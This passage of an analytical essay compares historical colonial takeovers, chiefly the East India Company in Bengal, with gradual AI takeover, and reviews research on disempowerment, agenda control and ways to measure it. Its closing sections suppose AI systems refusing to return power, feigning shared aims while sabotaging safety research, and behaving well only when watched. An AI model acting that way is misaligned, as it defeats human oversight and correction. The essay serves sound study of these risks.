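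By these rules, it would be unfair to blame Aurangzeb's officials for readmitting the English in 1690, since they had just defeated the English and had the precedent of Hooghly. The charge against Siraj is much stronger, because he let the English survivors stay at Fulta after seeing the cannon in their fort. He had a rival to fight that autumn, but he had just gathered an army large enough to take Calcutta.

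## What the cases suggest about noticing a gradual AI takeover

Like a nawab of Bengal in 1750, people judging AI today don't know how events will turn out. Several writers have looked to earlier conquests for guidance. Daniel Kokotajlo uses them to argue that a small newcomer could defeat a much larger power, and Allison Stanger uses them to argue that a society can lose control almost without noticing.

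### Kokotajlo's conquistadors

Kokotajlo concludes that AI systems would not need godlike technology to take over. The conquistadors won largely through local alliances, even while fighting one another. By analogy, AI systems might advise one human faction in a struggle against another and end up as the real rulers. In Bengal, Mir Jafar similarly used the East India Company's troops to take the throne and then needed them to keep it.

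Kokotajlo's cases are fast conquests, so they are little help in judging whether people would notice a slow one. They are good evidence that a small force can sometimes win, which is all he claims, but they don't show how often. He says the conquistadors had few failures, so he did not pick only the successes. Other European ventures did fail, including the Portuguese post at Hooghly and the Dutch colony on Taiwan.

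His argument about the point of no return, also from 2020, is more relevant to a slow takeover. In one of his examples, fairly weak AI systems spread through the economy and earn so much money that nobody can win the political fight to restrain them. Human politicians would still hold office, much as Kalākaua remained king of Hawaii after 1887.

### Did few contemporaries notice the Company?

In the essay reprinted by (Roughly) Daily, Stanger compares Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency, among other modern examples, to the East India Company. The department began with access to the US government's payment systems, officially to find waste, and within weeks there were reports that its staff could alter federal databases.

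The evidence from Bengal does not support her claim that few contemporaries noticed the Company taking power. Murshid Quli Khan objected to its acquiring more villages in 1717. Alivardi Khan probably foresaw a European conquest in the 1750s, Siraj ud-Daulah captured Calcutta in 1756, and Mir Qasim built an army to escape the Company's control. The decisive change was not especially gradual either, since it took eight years and included the battles of Plassey and Buxar.

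People in Britain noticed too. Srivastava's *Corporate Sovereign Awakening and the Making of Modern State Sovereignty* uses the records of 16,740 meetings of the Company's managers and shareholders between 1678 and 1795. As the Company grew through wars, it came to treat its authority as its own right, not a privilege delegated by Crown and Parliament. This caused a reckoning within the English state, which had until then tolerated ambiguity about the source of that authority.

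A narrower version of Stanger's claim fits the evidence better. Many people noticed the Company's growing power, but few seem to have expected it to govern Bengal, even among those who plotted with it in 1757.

Stanger's modern example also came to public attention within weeks, so it is weak evidence of an unnoticed change. It better supports her other argument, quoted in The Jackpot's *The AI Raj*, that democratic institutions react too slowly. A congressional inquiry takes months or years, while a firm can deploy software overnight. Stanger thinks governments can move faster, and cites Taiwan's use of an online platform that lets thousands of citizens help form policy.

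Stanger worries mainly about companies and their owners, who could gain power over everyone else while keeping full control of their AI systems. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* therefore recommends asking who has control and at what level. It also points out that people can lose control without AI gaining it, if AI disrupts the systems they rely on to get what they want.

### Why noticing might not be enough

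Kulveit and colleagues argue that people would not necessarily notice a gradual loss of influence and coordinate to stop it. Their reasoning has six steps:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human work.
2. As AI becomes better or cheaper at that work, organisations that keep people in charge fall behind competitors that don't.
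3. Institutions then need people less, and people lose influence over them. A state that lives on taxes from AI profits, for example, has little reason to give its citizens representation.
4. People try to protect themselves through an institution that still serves them. They might ask the state to share out the profits from AI, but they would then depend on the state just as it stopped depending on them.
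5. Meanwhile, companies that profit from AI use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which makes protection harder to win.
6. A country that limits AI on its own may fall behind countries that do not, so limits need international agreement.

Only the first step of the argument explains why people might miss the danger. Institutions have always needed human work, so nobody has seen how they behave without it. Economic growth could also hide the change, because people might become richer while their share of influence fell. The other steps would work even if everyone understood them, so the argument is more about people being unable to stop a danger they see than about failing to see it.

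In an August 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, David Duvenaud, one of the paper's co-authors, compared humanity to English aristocrats before the Industrial Revolution, who owned the land, had the political connections and could see what was happening, but mostly missed out on the new wealth. He expects the early years of an AI economy to be pleasant for most people. He thinks politicians will promise to keep humans in charge, but that competition will prevent them from keeping that promise.

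*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that losses of control over military systems may be too subtle to detect until people have already ceded their authority. It suggests looking for trends over long periods.

### Would people resist?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios treat people as onlookers. In his view, Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that worsens the loss of influence but leave out reactions that would slow it. He expects conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose incomes depend on AI, and people who lose their work or autonomy to it.

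English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and rioters destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Jedlička sees early signs of similar resistance in hunger strikes against AI development, attempts to corrupt its training data, and writers' strikes over its use. Because people also react to what they expect AI to become, they could cause an upheaval, which he calls a social singularity, before AI is capable of causing one itself. He thinks different laws and institutions in the United States, Europe and China also make a uniform worldwide decline unlikely.

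The cases support Jedlička's prediction of resistance, because people in all seven organised against the newcomers, but five still ended in displacement. The loyalists he imagines, who resemble the factions that sided with the Company in Bengal or the English in New England, could make resistance fail. Jedlička accepts that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. Kulveit and colleagues consider a revolt but expect that a state with AI security forces could suppress it.

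A more optimistic objection is that a slow danger gives people time to study and correct it. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that if AI systems are truthful and broadly do what their owners want, they will warn political and business leaders who are about to lose power, and that these leaders are few enough that they should be able to coordinate. The essay considers it more likely that power would concentrate in a small group of people, which would still be a loss of control for everyone else.

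Hawaii's rulers had plenty of time and advice after David Malo's warning and were still displaced, so the case offers little support for the idea that time and advice are enough. The essay also describes how the safeguard it proposes could fail if people come to prefer AI systems that play down the danger.

### Would a loss of relative power matter?

In a January 2025 reply to Kulveit and colleagues on an online forum, Matthew Barnett used the example of the aristocracy to reach the opposite conclusion from Duvenaud's. Aristocrats lost power as a class as industry grew, he wrote, but they did not necessarily become worse off as individuals. He argued that people in an AI economy could likewise live on property and investments, as retirees do now, with the law protecting them. He added that AI systems might deserve moral consideration too.

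Ian Turner replied that chimpanzees could not have protected their habitat by making laws for humans. He also thought AI systems would earn higher returns on their capital and eventually own all capital. Duvenaud believes the aristocrats ended up slightly poorer in absolute terms.

Barnett's argument is about whether displacement would be bad, since people could keep their wealth and still lose control permanently. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the same distinction and counts a loss of control as permanent only if people also lose every realistic means of regaining influence.

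History partly supports Barnett. The nizams of Hyderabad kept their throne under the British. But other people could keep their property only if the government that had taken control let them. New Zealand's settler government confiscated land from Māori who had not fought, and the United States kept the estate that Kamehameha III had tried to protect from annexation.

### AI as a tool or adviser

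People commonly think of AI as a tool, assistant or adviser. These categories describe many present uses well enough, as "merchant" described the English in Bengal for decades. The danger is that people will keep using them after they have begun to depend on AI systems for their decisions.

Benjamin Boudreaux's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (RAND, 2026) explains how an adviser could gain control without a formal vote by shaping which options people see. A minister might choose freely among three plans without knowing that an AI system had discarded a fourth.

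Some people already treat AI as more than an adviser. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI system. Among a small minority of users, some asked it for permission to make basic decisions and called it "Master", while others sent the romantic messages it wrote for them unchanged and later regretted it, saying "it wasn't me".

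There is also strong evidence that the public can imagine AI as a threat. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73 per cent of Americans were concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival. In Jervis's terms, these people have the concept of an AI threat, but they could still fail to apply it to the AI system they use at work.

Boudreaux suggests watching how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decisions a system handles. The comparable sign in Bengal was the East India Company's collection of taxes.

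### Measuring small losses of influence

Boudreaux thinks people could lose control through thousands or millions of delegations, each of which makes sense by itself. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (2026), he and the mathematician Alvin Moon try to measure this process by tracking decisive coalitions, which are groups whose members can settle a decision if they agree. A coalition is minimal if losing any one member would make it no longer decisive.

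Suppose a five-member committee decides by majority. Any three members are just enough to carry a vote, so there are ten minimal decisive coalitions. AI systems then replace the human members one at a time.

| Human members | AI members | Coalitions of humans only | Mixed coalitions | Coalitions of AI only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |

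If AI systems replace the members of a five-person committee one at a time, and the committee decides by majority vote, the third replacement lets the AI members decide without any human and leaves the humans unable to decide without AI. Counting seats would also miss a committee that stayed entirely human but relied on an AI system to choose its agenda. Moon and Boudreaux's model includes this kind of agenda control, as well as the removal of humans and the addition of AI members. In the model's end state, a single minimal coalition decides everything.

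Evidence about individual users is mixed. Sharma and colleagues looked for AI conversations that could distort a person's beliefs, value judgements or actions. The most common severe form, distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Moderate or severe cases became more common in users' feedback between late 2024 and late 2025, although the mix of people giving feedback may also have changed.

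Users gave these conversations higher ratings than average. According to Anthropic's summary of the research, however, users tended to rate such conversations poorly once they appeared to have acted on the advice. People who feel helped at each step have little reason to resist, but the lower ratings suggest that they can recognise some losses afterwards. The study covers one company's consumer chats, so it is not evidence that society as a whole is losing control.

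Dependence on AI at work is harder to judge. Sharma and colleagues note that people rely on AI assistants for help with decisions at work, and that ChatGPT alone had more than 800 million weekly users. But *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out that programmers who use AI to write all their code have not necessarily lost power. It recommends interviewing people about how they use AI, as well as counting users.

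Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring AI's share of economic output, the share of major company decisions made mainly by AI, and the money AI systems spend without supervision. They would also track the complexity of laws, because people cannot easily control rules they do not understand. Duvenaud mentions a planned Gradual Disempowerment Index. But Moon and Boudreaux say there are no widely accepted measures yet.

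Without such measures, people's ability to respond might decline faster than they learn about the danger, which is how the defender in the earlier numerical example missed his chance to resist.

### Public concern and the means to act

AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), a survey of 2,140 US adults in late September, found that 64 per cent thought AI was developing too quickly, including majorities of Democrats and Republicans. About 80 per cent considered it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86 per cent supported independent safety standards for AI companies.

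These results make an entirely unnoticed takeover less plausible, but they do not show that voters can prevent one. AP-NORC also found that 39 per cent trusted neither main party to handle AI well. Americans want AI development slowed but not stopped, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, so they may still disagree about what they would give up. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that leaders of AI companies have called for a slowdown so regulation can catch up. President Trump has resisted because he fears China would gain an advantage.

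Edo's officials were similarly divided. They agreed that the West was dangerous but disagreed about how to pay for defence. Each AI company also has a reason to keep developing AI if its rivals do, and there is no world government to punish companies that break an agreement to slow down.

People can still withhold the electricity, chips and money that AI systems need. That puts humanity in a stronger position than Opechancanough in 1622, when the English no longer needed his people's trade, but this position could weaken. Boudreaux gives three reasons why a loss of control might become irreversible: AI systems in charge might refuse to return power, people might no longer have the skills to govern without them, and removing them might be too difficult and expensive. He and Moon therefore recommend testing whether organisations could go back to human decision-making, and keeping enough trained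 people to do it.

### Judging warnings without hindsight

Hindsight bias can't yet affect how people judge warnings of an AI takeover, because nobody knows whether one will happen. The outcome will determine whether today's warnings look obvious or, in many cases, foolish. Duvenaud puts the chance of losing much of what humanity values by 2100 at 70 to 80 per cent. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* considers it far less likely that all humans would lose power if AI systems did what their owners wanted. Future historians should judge both views by the evidence available now.

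Choosing a base rate for an AI takeover is also hard. Earlier technologies replaced people in particular tasks and left them other work to do, which is a good reason to doubt predictions of a takeover. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier technologies are poor comparisons because AI could compete with people at almost every mental task. A nawab had a similar difficulty deciding which past cases to compare with his own after the French success in Hyderabad.

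Even a low probability of takeover can justify precautions, especially reversible ones. RAND is developing "agency audits" to assess how each new AI model might affect human decision-making. If the danger proved imaginary, the audits would do far less harm than destroying hundreds of harmless trading posts.

### How AI differs from earlier newcomers

AI developers can test their systems before releasing them, study them while people use them, and change them. For example, Anthropic researchers conducted the study of Claude conversations with Duvenaud and another author of the gradual disempowerment paper. No society in the seven cases had comparable access to the newcomers. The Aztecs could not examine Cortés before he landed. But developers profit from AI, so they may accept risks that other people would refuse, as the Hawaiian chiefs did when they opened the land market.

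The warnings about AI also came early and in public. Kulveit and colleagues trace a version of their argument to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in 2002 described how humanity's potential or values might slowly erode. Qianlong sent his warning about the English in secret, and Synesius may have given his speech only to sympathetic friends, but people today can read and dispute the arguments about AI.

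AI may change more quickly than the earlier threats did, which would leave less time to write laws or negotiate with other countries. But faster change might also be easier to notice, and in Powell's model the shifts of power that provoke resistance are the large, rapid ones.

Some AI systems may hide what they are doing from their overseers. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* considers the possibility that AI systems could pretend to share people's aims while sabotaging the research meant to ensure that they do. According to *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Meta's safety policy lists a model's awareness of tests and monitoring among the abilities that could contribute to a loss of control. A model with that awareness could behave well only while people were watching. Measures such as RAND's examine who makes decisions, so they do not require anyone to read a model's internal activity. But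 an auditor would still need to find out which options an AI system had left off the agenda.
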